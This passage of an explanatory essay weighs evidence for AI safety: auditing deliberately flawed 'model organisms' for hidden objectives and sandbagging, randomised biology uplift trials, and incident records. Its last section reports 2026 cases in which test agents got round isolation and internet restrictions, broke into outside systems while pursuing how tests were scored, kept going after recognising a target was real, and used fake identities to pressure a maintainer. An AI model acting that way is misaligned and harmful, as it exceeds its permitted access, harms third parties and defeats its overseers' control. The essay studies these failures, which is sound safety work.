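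But the human trials also changed the endpoint, from deaths in the macaque study to how quickly a rash clears up. Very few people in the trials died. Mortality in PALM007 was 1.7 percent, or about ten people. The trial had about 300 patients in each arm and would have needed roughly 2,700 for an 80 percent chance of detecting a halving of that rate. Whether tecovirimat prevents deaths therefore remains untested in people. STOMP also put patients who had severe mpox, or were at high risk of it, into a separate group without a placebo, so the comparison left out many of those with the most to gain.

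The timing of treatment also changed. Rössler, Aid and colleagues (2026) point out in *Early treatment with tecovirimat against mpox disease in cynomolgus macaques* that patients typically entered PALM007 six days after symptoms began, and STOMP eight days after. The researchers infected 32 macaques with a usually non-lethal dose of clade II virus and began treatment two, five or nine days later, or gave none. When treatment began on day two, only two of eight animals developed lesions that progressed beyond flat spots. Treatment from day five reduced the lesions, and treatment from day nine had very little effect.

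Lesions healed no faster in any treated group, even in the animals in which the drug had prevented most lesions from forming. If the investigators had judged the drug in these macaques by time to healing, as the human trials did, they could have missed that it prevented lesions.

The experiment should be read with caution because the manufacturer, SIGA Technologies, paid for it, SIGA employees helped to design and analyse it, and the staff who counted lesions knew which animals had received the drug. In PALM007, patients who started treatment within seven days of their first symptoms did only slightly better than those who started later, and the difference could easily be due to chance. However, Russo and colleagues had published evidence that delay weakens the drug four years before the first trial began, so the idea was not invented afterwards to defend the drug.

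Neither the animal studies nor the human ones settled whether tecovirimat would work against smallpox, but the mpox outbreaks gave regulators a partial check in a substitute population, and one regulator changed an authorisation because of it. The mpox results are probably a reason to be less confident that the drug would help a smallpox patient who arrives with a full rash, but a much weaker reason to doubt giving it to somebody exposed the day before.

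### A substitute population for AI

An AI version of the Animal Rule would test a safety method, such as an audit for hidden flaws in a model. Nobody knows whether a released model has such a flaw, so if the auditors find nothing, the model may be sound or the audit may be poor. Researchers therefore need test cases in which they, but not the auditors, know whether the model has a flaw.

Engineers similarly test rocket parts in vacuum chambers and on vibration rigs before a launch. An AI testbed is a problem that resembles the real one but is much easier to grade. For example, developers may want to know whether a model trained to be honest on questions people can check will stay honest on questions nobody can check. They can train it on questions a ten-year-old could check and test it on questions that need a PhD. Experts can grade the harder questions, so developers can see whether the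 honesty carried over.

A closer parallel to an infected macaque is a model that researchers have deliberately trained to have a flaw. Researchers call these "model organisms", the biologists' term for laboratory mice and fruit flies. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with the concealed aim of getting high scores from the automated scoring systems used in training, including by exploiting their known mistakes. They gave it to four teams who did not know the aim. The three teams that found it could inspect the model's internal workings and training data, while the fourth team, which did not find it, could only converse with the model.

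Later work has replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can run many more audits. *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent on the same kind of hidden aim. A single investigation succeeded about one time in eight, and pooling many investigations raised that to about two in five. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) expanded the set of test models to 56, with 14 kinds of planted behaviour. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and some tools that did well on their own were little help to an agent conducting a whole audit.

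The UK AI Security Institute tried a harder version, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025). One team prepared a set of models, some of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately did worse on a test than they could. Another team tried to identify the sandbagging models but could not do so reliably. A little further training brought out the hidden ability, but it also improved some models that had not been sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been.

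These experiments supply numbers that an audit of a real model cannot. Let s be the chance that an audit finds a flaw that is there, and f the chance that it reports one in a sound model. A clean audit then multiplies the odds that the model is flawed by

(1 − s) / (1 − f)

Let s be the chance that an audit finds a flaw that is present. If s is three quarters, as the results from the four human teams suggest, and there are no false alarms, someone who thought a model 20 percent likely to be flawed should lower that to about 6 percent after a clean audit. With the single AI agent's success rate, the estimate should fall only to about 18 percent. Because four teams are a very small sample, the 95 percent interval for s runs from 19 to 99 percent, and the 6 percent could be anything from 0.2 to 17 percent. More audits of planted flaws would narrow that range, but they would not show that s is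 the same for flaws nobody planted. The FDA raised the same difficulty about repeated studies in one species.

### Do the testbeds meet the four conditions?

Researchers can easily meet the literal wording of the species condition by planting flaws in many different models by many different methods, and *AuditBench* partly does this. But the FDA wants species that are expected to respond as humans would, and nobody can yet say which planted flaws resemble those that arise naturally. If detection rates were similar across planting methods, one could guess that they would hold for natural flaws too. But they vary so much that the measured rate depends largely on which planting method is chosen. A tool can also succeed by exploiting the way flaws were planted. In TrojAI, a benchmark of models with planted triggers, searching for simple trigger patterns works well because most of the planted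 triggers are simple.

The AI testbeds come somewhat closer to meeting the endpoint condition, since the experimenters know for certain whether the auditors found the flaw. But finding a flaw doesn't prevent harm unless the developer then repairs the model or withholds it. The planted flaws are also fairly mild. Russo and colleagues counted macaque deaths, and no audit experiment measures a comparably serious outcome. The AI testbeds therefore replace the population and also use a weaker endpoint, a combination the Animal Rule does not allow.

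The rough equivalent of dose in an audit is the effort and access that auditors need. The four-team experiment suggests that access to a model's internals and training data matters a great deal, although four teams are too few to show how much. The tecovirimat researchers could compare macaques, rabbits and people by the concentration of drug in the blood. Audits have no such common measure, so nobody can use the hours spent on a small model with a crude flaw to work out how many hours an adequate audit of a much more capable model would take.

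Mechanism is the weakest of the four conditions. Tecovirimat targets a protein that the monkeypox and smallpox viruses share, which is a concrete reason to expect the drug to act on both. Researchers know how a planted flaw arose because they put it there, but they have no comparable account of how a capable model would come to hide a dangerous aim without anyone intending it, or of what that would look like inside the model. Planting a flaw with specially written training documents leaves those documents for an auditor to find, while a flaw that developed by accident may leave nothing similar. This gap also weakens the species and dose conditions, because choosing a representative flaw or scaling up an audit requires some idea of what the real flaw is like.

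Medicine managed for centuries without knowing mechanisms, but doctors could see whether their patients recovered. The FDA demands a mechanism specifically when doctors can't observe that outcome.

Developers could still arrange something like the mpox trials, using the unplanned flaws that training sometimes produces. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become excessively flattering. A developer that discovers such a flaw internally could give the model to outside auditors before announcing the flaw, and see whether they find it as often as they find planted ones. If they did much worse, the detection rates from planted flaws would need to be lowered. If they did equally well, that would support using planted flaws to predict how well audits find natural flaws that are similarly mild. It would not test whether audits find dangerous flaws,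 just as the mpox trials did not test the drug against smallpox.

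## What do human uplift trials measure, and what have they found?

A model that passes every audit for hidden flaws can still be dangerous if it helps someone do harm they could not have done alone. Researchers measure this help, called uplift, with trials designed like drug trials. They give a model to one group, withhold it from another, and compare how far each group gets on the same tasks. The main trials so far concern biology, where the fear is that a model could replace the expert an untrained attacker would otherwise need.

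### How an uplift trial works

Researchers first assign participants to groups at random, as in the drug trials. If participants chose their own group, the keenest users of AI would end up in the same one, and they might also be quicker learners.

Researchers must also decide what the control group may use, because this determines what the trial measures. Comparing AI users with a control group that has search engines and textbooks but no AI measures the total effect of language models, whereas giving the control group last year's model would measure only what the newest model adds. Nearly all the published work makes the first comparison, though keeping AI out is now harder because search engines show AI summaries above their results. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the largest laboratory trial so far, used firewalls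 to block all known AI tools for the control group. It also blocked email and messaging so that participants could not ask other people for help. Four of the 76 people in that group reported using AI occasionally anyway, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

Because there is no placebo for a chatbot, participants know which group they are in, and those without a model may get discouraged sooner. The people who assess the results don't have to know, though. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, staff mixed the samples from both groups before anyone assessed them. Only two coordinators, who took no part in the assessment, knew which group each sample came from.

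Finally, researchers need a harmless task to stand in for the dangerous one, as rabbitpox stood in for smallpox in the tecovirimat studies. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026), a position paper on how to run such trials, proposes rating many tasks on a common set of dimensions. Researchers would then trust a stand-in only if performance on it predicted at least a quarter of the variation in performance on similar tasks in new data. That would be better than choosing by intuition, but researchers can check the prediction only against other safe tasks, because nobody will run the dangerous one.

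Vaccaro and colleagues express uplift as a ratio:

U = performance with AI / performance without AI

A U of 5 means people do five times as well with the model as without it. If nobody in the control group succeeds and somebody with a model does, U is infinite, which the paper treats as a sign that the model has given people a new ability. An infinite U could also mean the control group was too small to include a rare success. The paper also recommends testing the model on its own, because a person who does no better than the model may only be passing on its answers.

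### Plans and questions on a screen

In early studies, participants worked only at a computer. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) randomly assigned some of its 100 participants to have access to GPT-4 and found gains too small to be statistically significant. *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, also found no significant difference between biological attack plans made with and without a language model.

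Anthropic has since run its own planning trials and published the results in its system cards, the documents that developers issue with a new model. In its 2025 novice trials, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, using either a Claude model or only the internet. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier uplift studies, such as those with 8 to 10 participants, as extremely small. The uplift Anthropic measured nevertheless contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards.

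Anthropic later tested people with more training. Its 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview reports trials with 33 PhD-level biologists. Those with a model scored 0.64 on average, 1.7 times the 0.37 average of those with only the internet, and the difference was statistically significant. However, the graders considered none of the plans fully viable.

These scores are shares of the available marks, so a plan with 64 percent may have no chance of working if the missing 36 percent includes an indispensable step. If every plan in both groups contains a mistake that would make it fail, the model has raised the marks by 70 percent without producing a workable plan, though it may still have brought its users closer to one. Vaccaro and colleagues also criticise the developers' studies for small samples, missing control conditions and methods too inconsistent to compare. In these trials, the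 company that wants to release the model also measures how dangerous it is.

Zhang and colleagues, many of them at the data company Scale AI or the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, ran a larger study on eight sets of biology questions and computing tasks. Ten people without a science background answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months, alternating between working with models and without them. Alternating is weaker than random assignment but lets researchers compare each person's results with and without models. Another 47 people with science backgrounds and programming skills typically did one long task each, with or without models. Participants had up to 13 hours for the most demanding tasks. The models included OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from halfway through, Claude Opus 4.

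The novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95 percent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The novices with models also beat the experts on three of the four question sets with expert scores. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, and some of the novices had experience testing and prompting language models.

The pooled figure of 4.16 is also easy to misread. The largest gain on any single set of tasks was about fourfold, so 4.16 is unlikely to be a plain average of the gains. It may be an odds ratio, which exaggerates the change in accuracy unless right answers are rare. Multiplying the odds by 4.16 would raise a score of 20 percent to 51 percent, which is still a large effect but only about a 2.5-fold increase.

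On questions on a screen, models working alone often did better than the novices using them, because the novices either overruled good answers or failed to ask for them. In a laboratory, the model cannot work alone because a person has to handle the equipment.

### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025) made the first randomised attempt to measure uplift in a laboratory. They recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never done laboratory work, and gave some a reasoning model and the internet and others only the internet. There was a hint of benefit from the model, but ten people are far too few to establish one.

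Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research group Active Site, then ran the same kind of comparison with 153 people. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks' hands-on experience of the main techniques. All had four hours of training in using language models before an independent statistician randomly assigned 77 to the model group and 76 to the internet group. They then worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between late June and late August 2025. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how.

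The participants attempted five harmless tasks that together simulate making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The model group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including those released during the trial, with the usual safety filters switched off. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body set up by AI developers, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but had no authority over the design.

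Before the trial began, the researchers had registered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome:

| Outcome | With models | Internet only | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, estimated afterwards from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

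People with models completed the core tasks slightly less often than people without them, but the difference could easily be due to chance. They did better on four of the five separate tasks, most clearly on cell culture, where they also succeeded about six days sooner. The p-value for cell culture success was 0.059, from a test that looked only for a benefit from the models. The result became significant when the researchers counted only people who had kept up their attendance (51 of 64 against 40 of 64). But people choose whether to keep coming, so random assignment no longer fully protects that comparison from bias. The researchers also did not adjust for testing several outcomes.

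The bottom row comes from a statistical model that the researchers fitted after seeing how few people had finished. It pools the five tasks, assuming that the effects on them are related, and gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI models help with a typical task. The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps, and the model group was ahead at 21 of them. This is suggestive, but the 21 results aren't independent, because anyone who gets stuck at one step also misses all the later ones.

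### What nine successes can rule out

Only nine people finished the core sequence. If two fewer people in the internet group had finished, the ratio would have been 1.3 instead of 0.79.

The trial was small because the researchers had expected far more people to succeed. They planned for success rates of 18.8 percent with the internet and 40.4 percent with models, a difference that about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect. In a companion survey, subject experts and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting events) expected 12 percent and 27 percent.

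To see how many participants the trial would have needed, let p₁ be the success rate in the control group and p₂ the rate with models. For a two-sided test at the 5 percent level and an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the number needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

If p₁ is 0.066 and models double it to 0.132, then

n ≈ 7.85 · 0.176 / 0.00436 ≈ 320

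The trial had 77 people in one group and 76 in the other, but even the more lenient one-sided test that Hong and colleagues used would have needed about 250 in each. They calculated that the trial had about a 36 percent chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the novices' odds of success, which here means a rise from 6.6 to about 12 percent.

The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out an effect, but the trial does provide some evidence against a doubling of the chance of finishing. If models had no effect, each of the nine finishers would be about equally likely to come from either group, and exactly four would come from the model group about 24 percent of the time. If models doubled the chance of finishing, about two in three finishers should come from the model group, and the same result would occur 10 percent of the time. The result is thus about 2.5 times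 as likely if models had no effect. Someone who initially considered these two possibilities equally likely should now assign a probability of roughly 71 percent to no effect and 29 percent to a doubling.

If the effect were fivefold, the same result would occur less than 1 percent of the time, which gives a likelihood ratio of more than 30 against an effect that large. This finding is more useful than the headline result. Models in mid-2025 did not enable novices to do this work routinely.

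Vaccaro and colleagues recommend building such reasoning into the trial from the start. Researchers would first choose the smallest uplift that would worry them (the paper's example is fivefold) and recruit enough people to have a 95 percent chance of detecting it. If they found no significant effect, they could call the model safe on that measure only if the result also passed an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects beyond a limit chosen in advance. The core result, whose interval ends at 2.62, would pass with a limit of five and fail with a limit of two. The right limit depends on how much risk a given uplift adds. For example, respondents in the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* associated a future fivefold result with a doubled likelihood of a human-caused outbreak.

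### Bad hands or bad advice?

The result surprised many experts, because the same generation of models was already beating virologists on written tests. One explanation is that lab work depends on tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire through practice and find hard to put into words. A chatbot can describe how to keep a sample sterile, but the novice still has to do it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits this explanation. Between the second and eighth weeks, the model group lost some faith in the models, while the internet group increasingly believed that a model would have helped.

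*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), an analysis by SecureBio and RAND, re-examined the model group's chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks for the DNA assembly task. Participants first had to choose which materials to combine and by which method, which they could do entirely at a computer. In the original coding, 56 of the 77 people in the group had requested the right materials but only 12 completed the task, so most seemed to have known what to do and failed at the lab work.

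But many of the 56 had requested several sets of materials, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 people used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did. The success rate at the hands-on stage was therefore as high as 41 percent, compared with 21 percent under the original coding. The transcripts showed that models had often given incorrect advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most consequential mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

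This makes the trial look dated, though it is hard to say by how much. Sixty people in the model group got as far as requesting materials. If a newer model had led all of them to choose correctly, and 41 percent had then succeeded at the bench, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is generous, because the 29 who chose correctly may have been more careful or more able than the others, and Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that people who chose wrongly might have failed at the bench anyway. It also covers only one of the three tasks in the core sequence. Still, it is about double the actual number, and the trial was too small to detect an effect of that size.

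Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), researchers at SecureBio, argue more broadly against relying on inexperience for protection. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, they object that "tacit knowledge" lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without, whereas diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills. They note that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in the biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and that high-school students compete in engineering living cells.

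The degrees are weak evidence about lone beginners because students have teachers to correct them and years to learn. The trial is closer to the disputed case, and it partly supports each side. Its designers had expected cell culture to be hard because it requires sterile technique and the ability to recognize healthy cells. More than half of the internet group managed it without any teaching, which supports Jia and colleagues. But 144 of the 153 participants failed to complete the core sequence in eight weeks, even with a stocked laboratory.

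If novices failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, better models would make little difference until they could watch the novices work and correct their mistakes. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, uplift should rise with each generation of models. The reanalysis gives some support to the second explanation, but settling the question would require giving a 2026 model to a new group of novices, because the old transcripts cannot show what those participants would have done with better advice.

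### What separates a trial from an attack

Even a perfect repeat would measure only what volunteers do in a supervised laboratory. An attack would differ in several ways, some of which affect the chance of success in both groups without changing the ratio between them. The table therefore shows effects on the chance of success separately from effects on the ratio, using the trial by Hong and colleagues as the example. The directions of these effects are judgements, since nobody has measured most of them.

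| In the trial | The success rate is probably | The measured uplift is probably |
|---|---|---|
| Paid volunteers without an attacker's motive | Too low | Too low, if determined people learn to get more from a model |
| 39 sessions of four hours | Too low | Too low or too high |
| Equipment and materials provided, tasks simplified, no need for secrecy | Too high | Too low, if models can also help with those problems |
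| Everyone works alone | Too low | Too high, because colleagues can replace some of a model's help |
| Novices only | Too low | Perhaps too low |
| Safety filters switched off | Too high for users who face the filters | Too high for the same users |
| Models from mid-2025 | Too low | Too low |

It is unclear how a longer trial would have changed the ratio. If models mainly make people faster, as the six-day lead in cell culture suggests, the internet group would have caught up and the ratio would have shrunk. But more of the model group had reached the later steps when the trial ended, and some of them might have finished with another two months, which could have raised the ratio.

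A more determined person could seemingly do better, since forty percent of the model group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But the participants who used the models most did not succeed significantly more often at cell culture, the only task with enough successes to check. That comparison is imprecise, and usage was not randomised, so the heaviest users may have been people who were struggling and asked for more help.

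AI's effect on skilled users is the most uncertain. In OpenAI's 2024 study, biologists with doctorates gained 0.88 points out of ten in accuracy from GPT-4 and students gained 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. Experts would plausibly gain more because they know what to ask and can recognise a wrong answer. They also start much closer to success. An expert whose chance of completing a difficult project rises from 30 to 45 percent has an uplift of only 1.5, but gains more percentage points than a novice who goes from 1 to 5 percent, an uplift of 5. No published randomised trial has tested experts in laboratory work, and the novice trial did not test teams.

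Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from models despite safeguards. This suggests that switching off the filters in the laboratory trial made less difference than one might expect, though a novice may not notice when a model has left something out. Developers have also tightened their filters since then. According to the Hindustan Times, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with filters so strict that they blocked many ordinary biology questions, then cut those false alarms by about 85 percent in August 2026.

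The rows can't be added up to give a net direction because their sizes are unknown. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. In a post for METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, one of the people who ran the trial was also unsure whether such trials overstate or understate AI's real-world effects.

### Trials and release dates

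A more practical problem, according to the METR post, is that trials are slow. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running, and developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. The trial cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of building a leading biology benchmark, but it also took four people more than a year of dedicated work, and the post identifies skilled staff as scarcer than money.

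It proposes to keep using benchmarks for each release and to run a large trial about every six months, covering several models at once. Adding another model is straightforward once participants have been recruited. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* also calls for regular repeats. The arrangement would resemble accelerated approval, except that the later trial would confirm only uplift. It also depends on being able to reverse the release. A developer can tighten the safeguards on a model that runs on its own computers, but cannot recall one that people have already downloaded.

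As of late November 2026, no randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published, although the models have changed considerably. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the OpenAI model outscored every human expert on each of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

In the meantime, developers run biology tests such as those that *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes from OpenAI's documentation for a still newer model. In one, the model had to carry out several weeks of laboratory work in a simulation of an advanced facility, and OpenAI writes that it does not yet have a threshold for a worrying result. In another, two leading experts in pandemic science tried to get new ideas for biological threats from a version without safeguards, using brief, open-ended prompts like those of someone with no specialist knowledge.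 They concluded that the model struggled to combine known concepts into anything novel. This is relevant evidence about the model, but OpenAI cannot calculate an uplift from a test with two experts and no control group.

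## What can incident records say about larger failures?

Incident records cover what AI systems have already done in the world, unlike uplift trials. An incident is a recorded event in which an AI system caused harm, or acted outside its permitted limits in a way that could have caused it. Incidents are far more common than catastrophes, and other industries have long used them to estimate the risk of accidents too rare to measure directly. To do the same for AI, an analyst needs a fairly complete record and some way to judge how close each event came to something worse.

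### What gets recorded

Two public databases rely mainly on published reports. The Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit, runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and groups reports of the same event under one number. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses software to find and classify news articles. The monitor separates incidents, in which harm has happened, from hazards, in which harm could plausibly happen.

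Both omit events that nobody has written about, and an entry's date may not be when the event happened. The OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), a monitor entry with an AI-generated summary, is dated 1 September, but the break-ins it describes happened between April and July.

Governments have also begun to require reports from the developers themselves:

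| Law | What developers must report | How fast | To whom | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption of critical infrastructure | Without undue delay; a voluntary code sets 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The European AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No routine publication |
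| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, an authority such as the police | An anonymised annual summary |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | An annual report |

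The EU act separately requires makers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to report serious incidents. Once the rules for those systems apply, makers will usually have 15 days to report, and less time for deaths and serious disruption of infrastructure.

California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries caused by losing control of a model or by tampering with or theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. A fourth category, which requires no injury, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes the law's threshold as high and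 reports that campaigners want it lowered to cover more events like the 2026 hackings described below.

There appear to be no official figures yet. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to California's register of required reports (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). It will cover only incidents that the Office of Emergency Services has reviewed. The California Legislature exempted the underlying incident reports from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) notes that even the versions sent to lawmakers may have trade secrets removed. Outside researchers will therefore probably be able to see how many incidents there were, but not enough about each one to judge how serious it was.

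The definition may also change soon. In November 2026, California's governor released recommendations that would expand incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). If the legislature adopts them, the count will probably rise even with no change in how AI systems behave.

### How a nuclear regulator scores a near miss

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power and was not damaged. Eighteen months later, a very similar sequence melted part of the core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A review group had recommended in 1978 that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) analyse such accident precursors as they appeared. The NRC set up a programme to do so in the summer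 of 1979, shortly after the accident, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (2004).

A precursor is an incident that completes part of a sequence of failures leading to a catastrophe, which for the NRC means damage to the reactor core. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) describes how analysts score precursors. They start with reports that plants must file and screen out about 85 percent of them. For the rest, they adjust a risk model of the plant to match what went wrong, then calculate the probability that the remaining protections would also have failed. If an event such as a loss of power set off a sequence, the score is the probability of core damage given that event. If equipment was only out of order for a time, the score is the resulting increase in the probability of core damage over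 that period.

A score of at least one in a million generally makes the event a precursor, and one in 1,000 makes it a "significant" precursor. In 1996, for example, a transformer fault during a storm cut the Catawba 2 reactor off from outside power, and a faulty breaker left one of its essential electrical circuits dead for nearly two and a half hours. The NRC scored this at one in 500. It scored Davis-Besse's 1985 loss of feedwater, which an operator's mistake made worse, at one in 100.

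Analysts can then add up the scores. If a year has k precursors with scores p₁ to pₖ, the expected number of core damage accidents from them is approximately

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ

If four precursors occur each year and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escalating into an accident, the yearly risk of an accident is about 0.4 percent (4 × 0.001). Analysts can make this estimate without waiting centuries to observe an accident.

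Adding up the scores also shows differences in risk that a plain count misses. The NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (2025) lists 74 precursors over ten years, two of which account for about 65 percent of the total risk. On average, each of those two carried about 67 times as much risk as one of the other 72. Without them, the count would fall only from 74 to 72, but most of the measured risk would be gone.

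For AI, there is no agreed value for the escalation probability. With the same four precursors a year, the answer could be almost anything:

| Chance that a precursor escalates | Yearly risk from four precursors |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 34% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0004% |

Estimating the escalation probability from the incident record, by counting the precursors that did not escalate, has the same problem as counting queries instead of years. If next year brings as many precursors as the average year so far, ten years without a catastrophe still give an upper bound of 26 percent on the yearly risk. Recording more near misses does not tighten this bound unless the escalation probability comes from another source.

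Nuclear plants test their emergency generators every month, so engineers know roughly how often one fails to start. They have similar records for pumps and valves, and can multiply these failure rates to estimate the probability of an accident sequence that has never run to completion. AI has no comparable list of protections with a known failure rate for each. The NRC's programme also leaves out security-related reports, so it offers no direct model for scoring a deliberate attack.

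### Heinrich's ratio

A fixed ratio of small accidents to large ones would also provide the missing number. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company, proposed one in his 1931 book *Industrial Accident Prevention*. He estimated that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. If AI incidents followed the same pattern, about one in 330 would be serious.

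Heinrich's claim concerned accidents of the same kind happening to the same person, though people often apply it more broadly. His original records have not survived, so nobody can check the figures. But even a reliable ratio would not show that large accidents have the same causes as small ones, or that preventing the small ones would prevent the large ones.

The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery in 2005, which killed 15 people, is the standard counterexample. An independent panel led by James Baker found that BP had taken falling personal injury rates at its American refineries as a sign that the risk of explosions was under control. But the boots and gloves that can protect workers from falls and cuts don't stop a tower from overfilling with flammable liquid while its level gauges give false readings. Similarly, Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang found that large American airlines with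 more non-fatal incidents in the 1990s had, if anything, lower passenger death rates. Perhaps the safer airlines were also better at reporting incidents.

Many entries in AI incident databases cover harms such as deepfake scams, false arrests after a face-recognition error, and bad advice from chatbots. A fall in deepfake scams would be no reason to expect fewer engineered viruses. We can learn about a catastrophe from smaller events only if they share a mechanism with it. The most relevant ones so far happened in 2026, when AI agents (models that carry out long series of actions on computers) attacked systems they had no permission to access.

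### What agents did in 2026

Three organisations disclosed such events within about a month. All three were testing how well models could attack computer systems. They had left off safeguards that released versions normally have, so that they could measure the models' full abilities.

The largest event began at OpenAI. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes agents that were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access. They got around both restrictions, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and took some private data. OpenAI invited staff from two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an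 improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

OpenAI's records of the agents' reasoning suggest that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Many had been given impossible tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. Some agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds and joined anyway, while others refused to take part.

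The disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which a model broke into real systems, belonging to three organisations in all. According to their instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. In the most serious case, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, 15 outside computers ran harmful code that a model had published.

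Anthropic considers these incidents closer to operational failures than alignment failures, because the models had reason to treat what they found as part of a simulation. This is a fair point for much of what happened, but it is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised in its written reasoning in all four of its runs that the system was real. It continued in all four, although in two it concluded that the real company must be part of the exercise. A newer internal model stopped once it concluded that its target was real.

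The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report*, published in August, describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action directed at real people or organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person who had to approve it, but that person refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases the margin between failure and success had been narrow.

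AISI's figures are unusually useful because they have a denominator, the number of runs against which to set the count. They can even be split by model:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% |

The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. The uncertainty for Mythos 5 is therefore wider than the 95 percent interval of roughly 11 to 35 percent that assumes independence. AISI had also misconfigured the task in a number of runs, so that an agent would wrongly conclude that no solution existed within the rules. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because earlier models had not seemed to need that instruction.

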